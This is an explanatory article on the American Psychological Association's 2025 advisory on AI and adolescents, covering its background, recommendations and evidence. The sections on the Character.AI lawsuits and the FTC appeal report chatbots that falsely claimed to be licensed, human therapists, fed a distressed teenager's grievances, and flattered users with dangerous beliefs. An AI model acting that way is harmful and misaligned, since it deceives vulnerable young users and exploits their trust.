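# The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on artificial intelligence and adolescent well-being

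## How the APA came to write about AI and teenagers, 2023 to spring 2025

The American Psychological Association (APA) released *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, a health advisory, on 3 June 2025. It makes ten recommendations on how companies should build artificial intelligence for young people and how parents, schools and governments should deal with it. The advisory has drawn attention because the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States took a position on teenagers and chatbots while there was still little research on the subject, and because the APA has since cited it when asking Congress for new laws.

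### The APA and the standing of its advisories

The American Psychological Association shares its initials with the American Psychiatric Association, which represents physicians and publishes the standard American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. The psychological association's members include researchers, clinicians, teachers and consultants. It has over 173,000 members, counting students and affiliates, according to *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025). Mitch Prinstein, the association's chief of psychology, led the work on the AI advisory.

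An APA health advisory sums up the research on a health question and recommends action. It has no legal force, and a psychologist who ignores it breaks no rule of the profession. A footnote to the *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023), the model for the 2025 advisory, explains that the recommendations carry out resolutions of the APA's Council of Representatives and "are not professional practice guidelines". An advisory is useful because lawmakers, schools and journalists can cite it as a statement from a scientific body. The APA had lawmakers in mind from the start. The 2023 panel thanked the association's director of congressional relations for "outstanding contributions", and a 2024 follow-up also thanked its chief advocacy officer.

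### Three documents before the AI advisory

Thema Bryant, the APA's president in 2023, formed a panel to review the scientific literature on social media and write guidance. When it announced the guidance, the American Psychological Association (2023) compared social media training to the training young people need before they get a driving licence.

That panel made ten recommendations in May 2023. It wanted adults to monitor social media use by most children aged about 10 to 14, and then to monitor it less closely as they got older. It wanted companies to adapt features such as the "like" button and endless scrolling to what adolescents can understand and control. Other recommendations covered sleep, hateful content, comparing one's looks with other people's, and screening for use that a teenager cannot stop. Using social media, the panel wrote, "is not inherently beneficial or harmful to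 young people", and in most cases the effect depends on the teenager, their circumstances, and what they see and do online. The panel encouraged some uses, such as isolated teenagers looking for others with the same health condition.

The APA also acknowledged gaps in the evidence behind its 2023 recommendations on social media. Few findings pointed to cause and effect, partly because independent scientists could not see data held by technology companies. Long-term studies of the same adolescents were often missing, and few researchers had studied marginalised groups. The University Times, a University of Pittsburgh newspaper, reported in an article on a local member of the panel that nobody could determine from the public research whether social media was the cause of harm to young people. The US Surgeon General still endorsed the recommendations. The APA gave this advice before the causal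 question had an answer, and it did the same with AI two years later.

In April 2024, the American Psychological Association's *Potential Risks of Content, Features, and Functions* took a sharper tone. Nearly the same panel complained that companies had made few meaningful changes and that the federal government had adopted no policy. The panel now matched each platform feature to a weakness of the developing brain. From about the start of puberty, the panel wrote, young people become unusually sensitive to praise and attention from their peers, while the brain regions that restrain impulses mature later. Likes and follower counts exploit this sensitivity, and endless scrolling exploits the weak restraint.

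AI first appeared here as the software that picks what a user sees next. The APA warned that such recommendations could be "especially influential and hard to resist" for adolescents, and suggested limits on the use of young people's data to personalise them. The evidence for this warning was slight, consisting of one 2020 study of how people use recommender systems and general findings about the adolescent brain. Much of the later advisory relies on the same kind of inference, from what psychologists know about adolescents to what a new technology will probably do to them.

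The 2024 document also argues against the remedies that politicians favor most. It says a fixed age limit ignores how differently adolescents mature, leaves everyone above the limit exposed to the same product, and cuts off some who benefit from it. Checking ages requires somebody to store identity documents, and may shut out young people who don't have them. Parental controls help some families, but many parents lack the time or skill to use them. The document concludes that policy will fail unless it requires companies to change the platforms themselves.

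In November 2024 the APA added recommendations on the videos that teenagers watch, and these already mentioned AI-generated content. A notice from the University of North Carolina School of Education, *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025), places the AI advisory next in a series after the social media and video reports. The APA had thus dealt first with AI that selects content and then with AI that generates it. It turned to a different kind of AI, chatbots that hold conversations, because of events outside this series.

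### Character.AI and the Federal Trade Commission

Character.AI is an app where users create and chat with fictional characters powered by generative AI. Many people use it for companionship. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to its chatbots. Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* that he had developed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of them. Garcia also said that one chatbot he talked to had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.

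A second suit followed in Texas in December. One of the teenagers in the suit, J.F., was a 17-year-old boy with autism who had turned violent towards his parents when they tried to limit his screen time. During that period he confided in a chatbot character that presented itself as a psychologist. According to the court papers, the chatbot replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you."

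These were the plaintiffs' accounts, though the transcripts in J.F.'s case confirm that a chatbot gave a troubled boy dreadful replies. Two such cases cannot establish how often this happens or how much the replies contributed to what the boys did.

Reports of the APA's response give different dates because the APA acted in several steps. In December 2024, its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. The letter became public in January. Mashable's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025) appeared on 10 January. By then an FTC spokesperson had confirmed that at least one commissioner had the letter, and the APA was still arranging a meeting. The APA's own notice of the appeal, which Prinstein cites, is dated 12 January. In February, Evans gave a presentation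 to an FTC panel, and the New York Times covered the presentation in a story that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted on 1 March.

Evans made two arguments that call for different remedies. In the letter, he argued mainly that chatbots were falsely presenting themselves as human beings and licensed psychologists. Stopping this, he wrote, "seems to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC", and he pointed out that Texas could already act against a person who made such a claim. In February, he said that chatbots agreed with users whose beliefs had become dangerous, and even encouraged them, where a trained therapist would have challenged them. A human who gave such answers, he said, could lose a licence or face a lawsuit. Researchers call this habit of agreement sycophancy. A rule against chatbots using the title "psychologist" would address the false credentials but not the sycophancy,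 since a chatbot can flatter a lonely teenager without claiming any title.

Character.AI replied that every chat carried a disclaimer that characters are not real people, that it had added a further warning to characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor", and that more than 80% of its users were adults. But when Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism tried a popular therapist character, it claimed to have a Harvard degree and a licence and insisted that it was human. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, told the New York Times that a notice at the edge of the screen does little when the conversation contradicts it.

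A better objection came from people who want chatbots to do some of this work. S. Gabe Hatch, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah, had 830 people compare comments by human clinicians and by ChatGPT on written scenes of fictional couples in therapy. On the whole, they rated ChatGPT's comments higher. Hatch argued that there are too few therapists and that regulation should not stifle a possible substitute, though he thought the chatbots still needed human supervision. His experiment has only limited relevance to the APA's complaint, because the participants were judging comments on invented couples, while the lawsuits concerned boys who had talked to a chatbot for months.

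The APA did not oppose chatbots in principle. Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, told Mashable that it wanted safe and effective products, and that people in need of help should be able to find them. She also supported robust age verification, although the APA's panel had raised doubts about it nine months earlier. The two positions are compatible if age checks are added to safer design, but the APA's emphasis had changed. Mashable also noted that no research yet showed which teenagers a chatbot was likely to harm.

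The FTC would not comment on the discussion. The APA's appeal to the agency dealt with one kind of deception, while the June 2025 recommendations covered many more issues, including homework, privacy, faked images and ordinary friendship with a machine. Prinstein said on public radio that the recommendations were needed because children believed false information from AI and were forming relationships with chatbots that might get in the way of real ones (Chatterjee, 2025, *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people*).

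### The panel

An expert panel wrote the advisory, and four of its members are known from their own statements or their institutions'. Prinstein, besides his post at the APA, is a professor of psychology and neuroscience at the University of North Carolina who has long studied how adolescents get on with their peers. Dorothy Espelage, a professor of education at the same university, works on bullying and school safety. Linda Charmaraman directs a laboratory on youth, media and well-being at the Wellesley Centers for Women, according to *Talking to AI*, the centre's notice of the advisory. Jacqueline Nesi is a psychologist at Brown University who studies children and technology. In *What should we do about kids and AI?*, she introduces the advisory as coming from the people behind the APA's earlier advisory on social media.

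The description fits all four, who had served together on the thirteen-member panel of 2023. Prinstein and Nesi had also written several papers together on adolescents and social media, which the 2024 follow-up cites. The four knew how adolescents respond to approval and exclusion, and they had watched social media reach children before anyone had thought about protecting them. They were also likely to see AI in terms of social media. The advice on AI resembles the advice on social media in several places, above all in the calls for products that differ from those for adults, lessons in school and more research money.

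None of the four named panel members works in AI engineering or for a technology company, though others on the panel may have had that background. It matters for the recommendations that depend on what developers can build, such as filters that catch harmful content without blocking a teenager's honest question about self-harm. The full list of the 2023 panel gives everyone's affiliation. Its members came from psychology, education, psychiatry, paediatrics and nursing, and none listed a technology company as an employer.

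In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist on the panel wrote that its task was to explore how AI tools may be affecting adolescents, and answered, "We are still learning." The psychologist expected both benefits and harms, depending on how the tools are designed and used, and thought that parents and companies should act without waiting for the studies.

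### What the advisory means by AI and by adolescents

The American Psychological Association uses two overlapping terms for AI. "Generative AI" covers applications that produce humanlike text, realistic images, audio or video. "Interactive AI" covers tools that people interact with directly, such as those for real-time conversation, personalised learning, relationships and tailored content recommendations. A chatbot like ChatGPT is both. A video feed that learns a viewer's taste counts as interactive AI even if people made every clip in it, so the term includes the recommendation software covered in the 2024 report. The APA also mentions automated decisions about school admissions, grades or medical diagnoses, where a young person may never use the software themselves.

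The 2025 advisory uses "adolescent" to mean someone between about 10 and 25. The reasoning comes from the APA's 2023 advisory, which counted adolescence from the first biological changes before visible puberty until the brain and the young person's social surroundings have settled, at roughly 25. The panel defends this wide range on the grounds that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence", as quoted by the UNC School of Education. The 2023 advisory also said that risks are probably greatest in the early years of adolescence.

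The breadth of the definition matters in practice, as Character.AI's reply to the APA shows. The company stressed that most of its users were adults, but Harris (2025), writing about the APA's letter, described those users as largely between 18 and 25. The APA also considers people of that age adolescents, and a company that turned on its protections only for users under 18 would miss them.

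## What the advisory asks for, and of whom

The panel addressed its recommendations to parents and other caregivers, teachers, lawmakers, people who work in technology, the platforms that build or host AI tools, and adolescents. According to the American Psychological Association, parents, teachers and young people can act on some of the recommendations straight away, while others need larger changes from companies and governments. None of the ten recommendations would ban a product or set a minimum age.

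Two psychologists have published summaries of all ten. Nesi, who sat on the panel, wrote a short "translation" of each for parents and marked the opinions as her own. The cognitive psychologist Althea Need Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, lists the measures in more detail and comments on some. Neither summary reproduces the full advisory, though other organisations have quoted passages from it.

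### Chatbots as friends, and products made for adolescents

The first recommendation concerns chatbots that companies market as companions or experts. The panel worried that adolescents are less likely to question a chatbot's accuracy or purpose, and that a relationship with one may get in the way of relationships with people. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the panel as writing that adolescents may struggle to tell "simulated empathy" from "genuine human understanding". They are therefore likely to trust and be influenced by characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

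The advisory asks developers to build features that prevent exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real relationships. For example, a chatbot could regularly remind users that they are talking to a bot and encourage them to turn to people they trust, especially when they are struggling. The advisory asks lawmakers for regulations to ensure that AI systems designed for adolescents protect their mental and emotional health. It asks parents and teachers to explain that AI-generated content can be wrong, what some bots are for, and how to recognise misinformation.

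Reminders that a chatbot is not human can help teenagers who are misled into thinking it is. For example, Prinstein told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that a chatbot may write that its parents are calling it to dinner. Attachment is harder to deal with. The Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Health Advisory on AI and Teens*, a guide for parents, points out that children can know they are talking to a machine and still form a bond with it. For these children, prompts to seek out other people matter more than reminders.

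The second recommendation is that AI for adolescents should differ from AI for adults. Nesi explains why by comparing AI to social media, where teenagers joined platforms built for adults in large numbers and basic protections were added only years later. She argues that companies can still design AI for teenagers from the start. The panel divided this task into five parts.

The advisory first asks for age-appropriate defaults, which are protective settings that stay on unless someone changes them. Most people never change their settings, so a default protects many teenagers who wouldn't turn on an optional setting. The advisory next asks for transparency and explainability, because teenagers know when they have opened a social media app like Instagram but may not know that a feed, a phone or a drawing app uses AI. Companies would have to tell them, and explain how the system works in words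 they can follow.

Reducing persuasive design would probably cost a company the most, since features such as endless scrolling exist to keep people using the product. Prinstein's examples for chatbots and social media include flattery and constant availability, which are harder to remove because answering at any hour is also what makes a chatbot useful. The fourth part, human oversight and support, could range from a help line to trained staff who review worrying conversations. The last part is rigorous testing, but neither summary states who should do it or whether a product must pass before release.

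The passage on design that Gallagher quotes also mentions "being trained on age-appropriate data". Developers train general chatbots on enormous collections of text, most of it by and for adults, and then adjust the finished model's behaviour. Taken literally, the phrase would require a separate model for adolescents, which goes much further than a change of settings. A developer might reasonably reply that a model has to be trained on descriptions of self-harm or grooming to recognise them in a conversation.

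### Learning, harmful content and health

The panel also encouraged using AI to help students brainstorm, organise and summarise material, and to give them feedback suited to their level. Its advice on these uses is mostly for students, who should question what the AI produces and use it to supplement their existing ways of learning. Nesi singles out active learning, in which students work with information and build knowledge from it instead of being lectured.

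Kaminske has many doubts about AI in education, including about its use for summarising, which is on the panel's own list. She argues that deciding what to write down is one of the first steps in learning from a lecture, and that a student who has AI summarise the notes loses that step. She still favours the recommendation because it leaves teachers and students to weigh the gains against the losses. However, it gives them little help in doing so. The same request for a summary may save one student time but let another skip work that would have taught them something.

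The panel asked developers to protect users from material that is inappropriate, dangerous, illegal or biased, or that might lead vulnerable young people to imitate it. Its reason is that exposure to harmful content is associated with anxiety, depression and other poor outcomes. Nesi adds that repeated exposure can dull young people's reactions and make false information more believable. The panel also said that users should be able to report what they see and adjust the restrictions, that companies should consult psychologists, educators and mental health professionals, and that adolescents and caregivers need materials that teach them to recognise such content. According to Prinstein's account of the advisory, the concern about bias arises because adults from unrepresentative backgrounds have designed most AI, and developers have often tested it on unrepresentative samples.

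These measures resemble social media moderation and fit chatbots less well. A platform can remove a reported harmful post so that nobody else sees it. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so a report can only help the developer change how the system answers later.

The advisory makes a separate recommendation on health information because teenagers look for it online, particularly on subjects they would rather not raise with an adult. Errors may lead to misdiagnosis and harmful behaviour, and they are more dangerous when teenagers ask in secret, because they are then less likely to check the answer with someone who knows better. According to Kaminske's summary, systems that give health information should ensure that it is accurate "and/or" warn users explicitly and repeatedly that it may not be. They should also display prominent disclaimers that the answers do not replace professional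 advice, and direct users to a counsellor, paediatrician or other suitable adult. Parents and teachers should repeat the warning.

The "and/or" means a company could add a warning instead of making its medical answers reliable, which is a much harder technical task. Character.AI had pointed to such warnings in response to the APA's earlier complaint. Kaminske connects this recommendation with the APA's February meeting at the FTC about chatbots that impersonate therapists, but neither summary lists a ban on such impersonation. Prinstein asked Congress for one three months after the advisory came out.

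### Privacy and likeness

Teenagers tell chatbots about their fears, their health and their sexuality. The panel wanted companies to be open about the data they collect, to give users control over it, and to limit its use in advertising, its sale to third parties, and any use beyond the purpose they collected it for. The panel also drew attention to biometric and neural information, such as readings from wearable devices, which AI may be able to use to infer a person's state of mind.

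Prinstein put this recommendation more firmly to the Senate, testifying that strong privacy protection must be the default for adolescents and that any sharing of data must require "a conscious and informed opt-in". Just before that, he had argued that most adolescents are incapable of meaningful, informed consent to AI companies' data collection. If so, it is hard to see how most adolescents could give that opt-in themselves. A parent could decide for a 12-year-old, but no one else can decide for a 22-year-old, whom the APA also counts as an adolescent.

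A person's likeness needs protection mainly from other users. Current tools let a classmate turn someone's picture or recorded voice into a fake video, and bullies use such material to humiliate people. Prinstein testified that a single photograph, such as one from a social media profile, is enough to make synthetic pornography.

The panel asks AI platforms to restrict the use of young people's likenesses so that users cannot make or spread this material. It asks schools to consider policies on hateful AI-generated content. It also asks adults to talk with teenagers, at home and in class, about the dangers of posting images and what to do if they come across a picture of a peer or themselves that may be inappropriate or illegal. The Spark & Stitch Institute suggests having these talks early and often, as part of conversations about sex and consent, and asking questions instead of making threats.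 It advises parents that a single dramatic warning about jail works far less well.

Advice about posting images offers limited protection, because a single photograph, such as a team picture on a school website, is enough to make a fake nude. Limits built into the tools would protect more people, but they depend on the tools' makers. A large company can block requests to undress the person in a photograph, but the makers of "nudify" apps sell that service, and voluntary guidance will not stop them. Prinstein later asked Congress for a federal right to sue people who make or distribute such images without consent.

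### Parents, schools and researchers

Parents have little time to study each new product, and many have never used the chatbots their children talk to. The panel therefore asked industry, lawmakers, educators and health professionals to produce clear guidance together. It also asked platforms for parental controls that people can find, understand and adjust, with interactive tutorials. The APA began this work itself with a guide called "Four ways parents can help teens use AI safely", which the Wellesley Centers for Women mention in their notice. Nesi, who finds many existing controls far from intuitive, also favors protective defaults, which work even when a parent does nothing. The panel also reminded adults that teenagers copy them, and Gallagher quotes its statement that it is critical "that adults model healthy behavior and critical thinking".

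The recommendation on AI literacy gives the most detail about schools. The panel wanted teachers to cover the subject in core courses, namely computer science, social studies and ethics, so that it also reaches pupils who do not choose a computing elective. Pupils should try AI tools, practise judging the output, and discuss privacy, bias and effects on society. Teachers need training in the same topics, including how algorithms become biased. The panel also asked lawmakers to develop national and state guidelines, and developers to explain their algorithms and data collection in language that non-specialists can understand.

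In the Spark & Stitch Institute's guide, the writer's youngest child said a picture was probably AI, but when asked how he could tell, he shrugged and said it just seemed like it. Such school lessons would have to teach children how to check a suspicion like his. They will miss many of the older people in the APA's age range, because those people have left school, and they will be slow to help the younger ones, because a state must first write guidelines and train teachers.

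The panel's last recommendation is to fund research. It asks for longitudinal studies, which follow the same adolescents over time and help to show whether loneliness leads teenagers to chatbots or results from using them. It also asks for other designs, such as experiments, that can identify causes more directly. Samples should be diverse, because a result from one group of teenagers may not hold for another. The panel also calls for researchers from different fields to work together and for access to data. Companies hold much of this data, and without it researchers have to rely on what teenagers remember or are willing to report about their conversations.

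Nesi cheerfully calls this item a "shameless" plug from the researchers in the room. It is hard to reconcile with the recommendation on privacy. If a company may use a teenager's conversations only for the purpose it collected them for, it could not simply pass them to a university. Consent or careful anonymisation might solve the problem, but neither summary mentions a procedure.

### A general chatbot and a 14-year-old

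Suppose a 14-year-old girl uses a chatbot built for the general public. She does homework with it, asks it about dieting, and talks to it late at night after a quarrel with her friends. If the developer adopted every measure in the advisory that applies to it, her experience would change roughly as follows.

| What she does | What would change | What the developer would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
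| Opens an account | Protective settings are on from the start, the company limits advertising and sale of her data, and her parents get controls with a tutorial | How to find out that she is 14, and who may switch a protection off |
| Talks for two hours about the quarrel | The chatbot reminds her that it is a bot, flatters her less, makes no attempt to prolong the chat, and suggests a friend or trusted adult | How often to remind her, and whether to end the conversation at some point |
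| Asks about a crash diet | She gets accurate information or repeated warnings, a disclaimer, and a suggestion to see a paediatrician or school counsellor | How many errors are acceptable, and whether warnings alone will do |
| Asks about self-harm | The chatbot withholds dangerous material, and she can reach human support | How to tell a request for methods from a request for help |
| Uploads a classmate's photo to alter it | The chatbot refuses to make a harmful image | How to recognise that a photo shows a young person, and which edits are harmless |
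| Asks how the chatbot works | She gets an explanation she can follow of the system and of what it records about her | How much to disclose |
| Receives a new version | The developer has tested it with young users in mind | Who runs the tests, and what result would stop a release |

A student's homework would change least, because the panel's advice on learning is mainly for students and their teachers. A developer could make a chatbot offer hints before giving finished answers, but the advice does not require it.

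Two companies could both claim to follow the advisory even if one showed a reminder once a day and the other stopped the conversation after an hour. Some of the measures also conflict. For example, staff can't notice that a teenager is in danger unless a person or software reads what she wrote in confidence.

### Thresholds, enforcement and age

The panel had some reason to leave out numbers. Kaminske concludes from the advisory that strict, uniform rules are difficult to write, since a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old may need different advice and two people of the same age may react differently to the same conversation. A fixed limit on daily use would also have been largely a guess in June 2025. But without any threshold, outsiders cannot check whether a company has complied, and companies decide for themselves what counts as enough.

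The panel also called for regulation without naming an agency to enforce it or a penalty for companies that ignore it. One reader told Nesi that the recommendations were great but that there was "zero reason to believe they'll happen", because company heads put profits over people. Prinstein addressed part of this gap in later testimony, which is not part of the advisory. He asked Congress to require independent testing before release for any system that children and adolescents may use. That wording would cover the general chatbot in the example above. The regulations in the first recommendation, as Kaminske reports them, concern systems "designed for adolescents", and the maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product is not one.

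Age causes the most trouble in practice, because a company cannot give adolescents different settings until it knows which users are adolescents. The panel recommended no method for finding out. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) describes a 2021 design standard, developed with the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, that at least makes the producer responsible for establishing users' ages. The producer can then write terms of use that young people of that age can understand. Each way of establishing age has a drawback. Children can lie about their birthdays, document checks are hard to reconcile with the panel's advice on privacy, and estimates based on behaviour can make users seem older or younger than they are.

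Even with a perfect age check, a company would be unsure what to do with the result. The APA's advisory covers ages 10 to 25, and no single default suits that whole range. Parental controls make sense for an 11-year-old but not for a 24-year-old. The APA responds that age is a poor marker of maturity. This is sound psychology, but a company has to apply defaults when an account opens, when it may know only the user's date of birth. To judge maturity, it would have to study how each young person writes and behaves, which would mean building the kind of psychological profile that Prinstein objected to in the Senate.

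A company could avoid much of the difficulty by giving everyone the protective settings and letting adults turn them off, though it would still need to know who is an adult. Age bands are another possibility, and the APA's 2023 advice on supervising social media use came close to using them. Prinstein used a simpler cutoff when he asked Congress for a privacy law to protect the data of "minors", which leaves out everyone from 18 to 25.

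## The evidence in June 2025 and what studies have found since

The panel could draw on three kinds of research in June 2025. Psychologists had studied adolescent development for decades, including how the brain matures and how teenage friendships relate to adult life. They had also studied older media, especially social media. Studies of young people using AI were recent and scarce because ChatGPT had been public for only two and a half years.

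Kaminske gives sources for three of the advisory's claims, and only one of those sources reports a test of an AI tool on its users. For the claim that adolescents look for health information online, she cites a 2025 article by Herriman, Tchen and Cafferty on young people's access to health information and care. For the claims about learning, she cites two 2024 papers by Sidney D'Mello of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues. One is about how a research institute wants to reimagine AI in education, and the other reports an experiment.

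### Learning with AI

In *Improving collaborative problem-solving skills via automated feedback and scaffolding*, D'Mello, Duran and colleagues (2024) tested CPSCoach 2.0, a program that analyses what people say while they solve a problem together and then coaches them. In spring 2021, 21 pairs of people from a large American university played a physics game by video call in five ten-minute rounds. The program scored each player on three skills: sharing knowledge, negotiating a plan and keeping the team on good terms. It then picked the player's weakest skill and gave a short lesson on it before each of the next two rounds.

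The researchers compared the skills the program coached with uncoached skills from the same group of players, matched by starting score. Up to the third round, the coached skills improved 80% faster. Then the players swapped roles and the program moved on to a second skill. Over the last two rounds, neither the coached nor the uncoached skills improved. The researchers suspected that a new role and a new lesson were too much at once, or that the players were tired.

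This is decent evidence that automated coaching can work on a small scale, but the experiment was quite different from a teenager using a chatbot. All 42 participants were adults, and their average age of 22.4 counts as adolescent only under a definition as broad as the APA's. The program gave scores and exercises but did not converse. Gallagher quotes the panel as writing that, according to research, AI's capabilities "make it easier for students to understand and retain key concepts". D'Mello and colleagues did not measure how much physics anyone learned, so their experiment supports the panel's point about personalised feedback but not its claim about understanding and retention.

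A Swedish study that Prinstein cited in his Senate testimony looks more directly at how teenagers use AI at school. *Adolescents' use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork* (Klarin, Hoff and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 385 pupils with an average age of 14 and, nearly a year later, 359 older students with an average age of 17. In the younger group, 14.8% used generative AI for schoolwork, compared with 52.6% of the older group. The pupils also filled in a questionnaire on executive functioning, the mental skills people need to plan, concentrate and hold back impulses.

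In both groups, users who had more trouble with these skills found AI more useful, particularly for completing assignments. The correlation for completing assignments was 0.44 among the younger ChatGPT users, though there were only 40 of them, and 0.29 among the older users. It was also 0.29 when teachers rated the older students. The researchers had grades only for the younger students, and found no significant link between grades and AI use.

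AI may help disorganised pupils keep up, or it may let them skip the work that would have taught them to organise themselves. The survey measured everyone only once, so its results cannot show which. Prinstein cited the study for the claim that young people think a chatbot's summary is more accurate than other information on the web. But Klarin and colleagues asked whether pupils found the tools useful, and a pupil can find a chatbot useful for finishing an essay while still doubting its facts.

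The Swedish paper also describes a study that bears more directly on the panel's claim about understanding. It was a quasi-experiment, which compares groups without assigning people to them at random. Older adolescent students with access to ChatGPT improved more in knowing, applying and reasoning than those without it. But Klarin and colleagues warn that pupils who rely too heavily on chatbots may weaken the abilities the chatbots replace.

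The students were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The panel's general statement that AI makes concepts easier to understand and retain is stronger than this evidence supports. Its advice to question what AI produces is sensible, but neither D'Mello's experiment nor the Swedish surveys tested it.

### From the adolescent brain to the chatbot

The recommendations on companions and persuasive design had less direct evidence behind them, and depend on a chain of reasoning. Prinstein set it out most fully in his testimony. In outline it goes:

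1. From about puberty, adolescents crave attention and approval from their peers.
2. The parts of the brain that restrain impulses do not finish maturing until the mid-20s.
3. Teenagers learn to get on with people through practice, which includes quarrels and rejection, and their success at it affects their health and work for decades.
4. Chatbots offer attention and approval at any hour, without the quarrels.
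5. Teenagers will therefore give chatbots time that they would have spent with people, and will learn less about getting on with others.
6. The harm could be serious and long-term studies take years, so companies and lawmakers should act now.

Decades of research support the claims about reward and self-control. Prinstein describes the mismatch between the two as "all gas pedal and weak brakes". The American Psychological Association (2024) had cited the same findings in criticizing likes and endless scrolling. In *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, the pediatric researchers Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) also treat adolescence as a sensitive period. Because these findings describe averages, they support protecting adolescents as a group but do not predict what a particular 16-year-old will do with a chatbot.

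There is also good evidence that teenage friendships are associated with later health. According to Prinstein, adolescents who do well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years, as well as higher salaries, fewer diseases and longer lives. He treats these outcomes as depending on the social skills people learn when young, but that is harder to establish because a popular teenager may also have an easy temperament or a stable family, and either could help in later life. For much of this list, he cites his own book for general readers, *Popular*.

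Prinstein cites a 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy in language models to support his claim that chatbots flatter. Such research can establish what chatbots write, but not how several years of flattery affect a teenager, and here his argument starts to extrapolate. He describes a cycle in which a teenager with poor social skills retreats to a chatbot, misses chances to practice those skills, is rejected by people more often, and retreats again. He cites no study that followed teenagers through this cycle, though it is plausible.

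The step about lost time is the weakest. Prinstein told the senators that every hour with a chatbot is an hour in which adolescents are not developing social skills with other humans. This is true of any hour spent alone. The lost time does harm only if the teenager would otherwise have spent it with people, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of watching videos alone has lost no practice at friendship. In June 2025 there was hardly any data on whether adolescents' time with chatbots mostly replaced time with people or time on other screens.

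Prinstein reasons in a similar way about bias. He describes a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients' care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The example shows that a widely used system can discriminate without anyone noticing. His next claim, that biased answers may become part of an adolescent's developing identity, is a prediction.

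### Acting before the long-term studies

The studies linking AI companions to loneliness in adolescents are mostly cross-sectional. If lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, researchers will find that chatbot users are lonelier, even if the chatbots have no effect or help a little. Prinstein acknowledged the design of these studies when he told the Senate that cross-sectional research with adolescents "consistently" linked AI companionship to greater loneliness and worse mental health. For this he cited one unpublished manuscript, whose title refers to young adults. The APA's definition of adolescents includes young adults, but senators thinking of 14-year-olds could easily have missed that.

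Another of his claims has weaker support. He testified that emerging research suggests young people confide in AI more readily than in trusted adults, and trust information from AI more than from their parents or teachers. The two works he cited, a longitudinal study of social media use and mental health and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators, do not mention AI in their titles.

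The APA replies that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on development already show where the risks are. Prinstein also pointed to social media, where regulation had not come in time, and acknowledged that some of his sources were preprints and preliminary data.

This reply is good when a safeguard would do little harm if the fear turned out to be wrong. A teenager loses almost nothing when a chatbot mentions that it is a bot, or when a company stops selling her data. The reply would be a much weaker defence of keeping isolated teenagers away from chatbots altogether, since some of them may benefit, but the panel did not ask for that. Even for low-risk safeguards, companies can use developmental research, such as work on how the prefrontal cortex matures, to decide whom to protect, but not to work out how often a reminder should appear or whether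 a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot will take notice of it.

### How many young people use chatbots, and for what

The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media. Soon after the advisory, in 2025, it reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and that more than half used one regularly. According to Scientific American, the term meant chatbots designed for personal or emotionally supportive conversation. Of the teenagers who had used one, 19%, or about 14% of all teenagers, spent at least as much time with it as with their real friends. The 14% is a better measure of the panel's worry than the 72%, which includes anyone who had tried a companion once.

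Prinstein cited a second unpublished manuscript, in which between 10% and 20% of children under 13 used generative AI on their devices, although the platforms are supposed to exclude them and some of the parents had installed controls or monitoring apps. In preliminary data, companion apps made up over 40% of the AI apps that children used.

In September 2025 Prinstein had seen no figures on how many young people used chatbots as therapists, and had only heard from college students that almost everyone they knew used them for psychological support. Surveys have since found lower rates. Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 13.1% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About two thirds of those users did so monthly, and 92.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. *More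 Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports a share of 19.2% in a later survey of the same age group, also covering 2025. If the two surveys are comparable, that is a steep rise.

In the later survey, 63.3% of those who responded about their use had not discussed it with anyone, which fits the panel's concern about teenagers asking health questions in secret. The high satisfaction in the earlier survey is not very reassuring, because users can be pleased with advice that is agreeable but wrong. In a separate November advisory, the American Psychological Association (2025) warned that most of the chatbots and wellness apps people turn to for such advice were not designed to give clinical feedback and may lack scientific validation.

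European figures bear on Prinstein's claim about whom young people confide in. The polling firm Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026, for the French privacy regulator and an insurer. Nearly half had discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* gives the shares who found it easy to talk about mental health and personal issues with each of the following:

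| Whom they talk to | Share who find it easy |
|---|---|
| Friends | 68% |
| Parents | 61% |
| A chatbot | 51% |
| Healthcare professionals | 49% |
| Psychologists | 37% |

Chatbots thus ranked behind parents and well ahead of psychologists. Young people can find a chatbot easy to talk to without trusting its information, so the survey does not refute Prinstein. But it suggests that, for many of them, chatbots compete more with professionals than with family.

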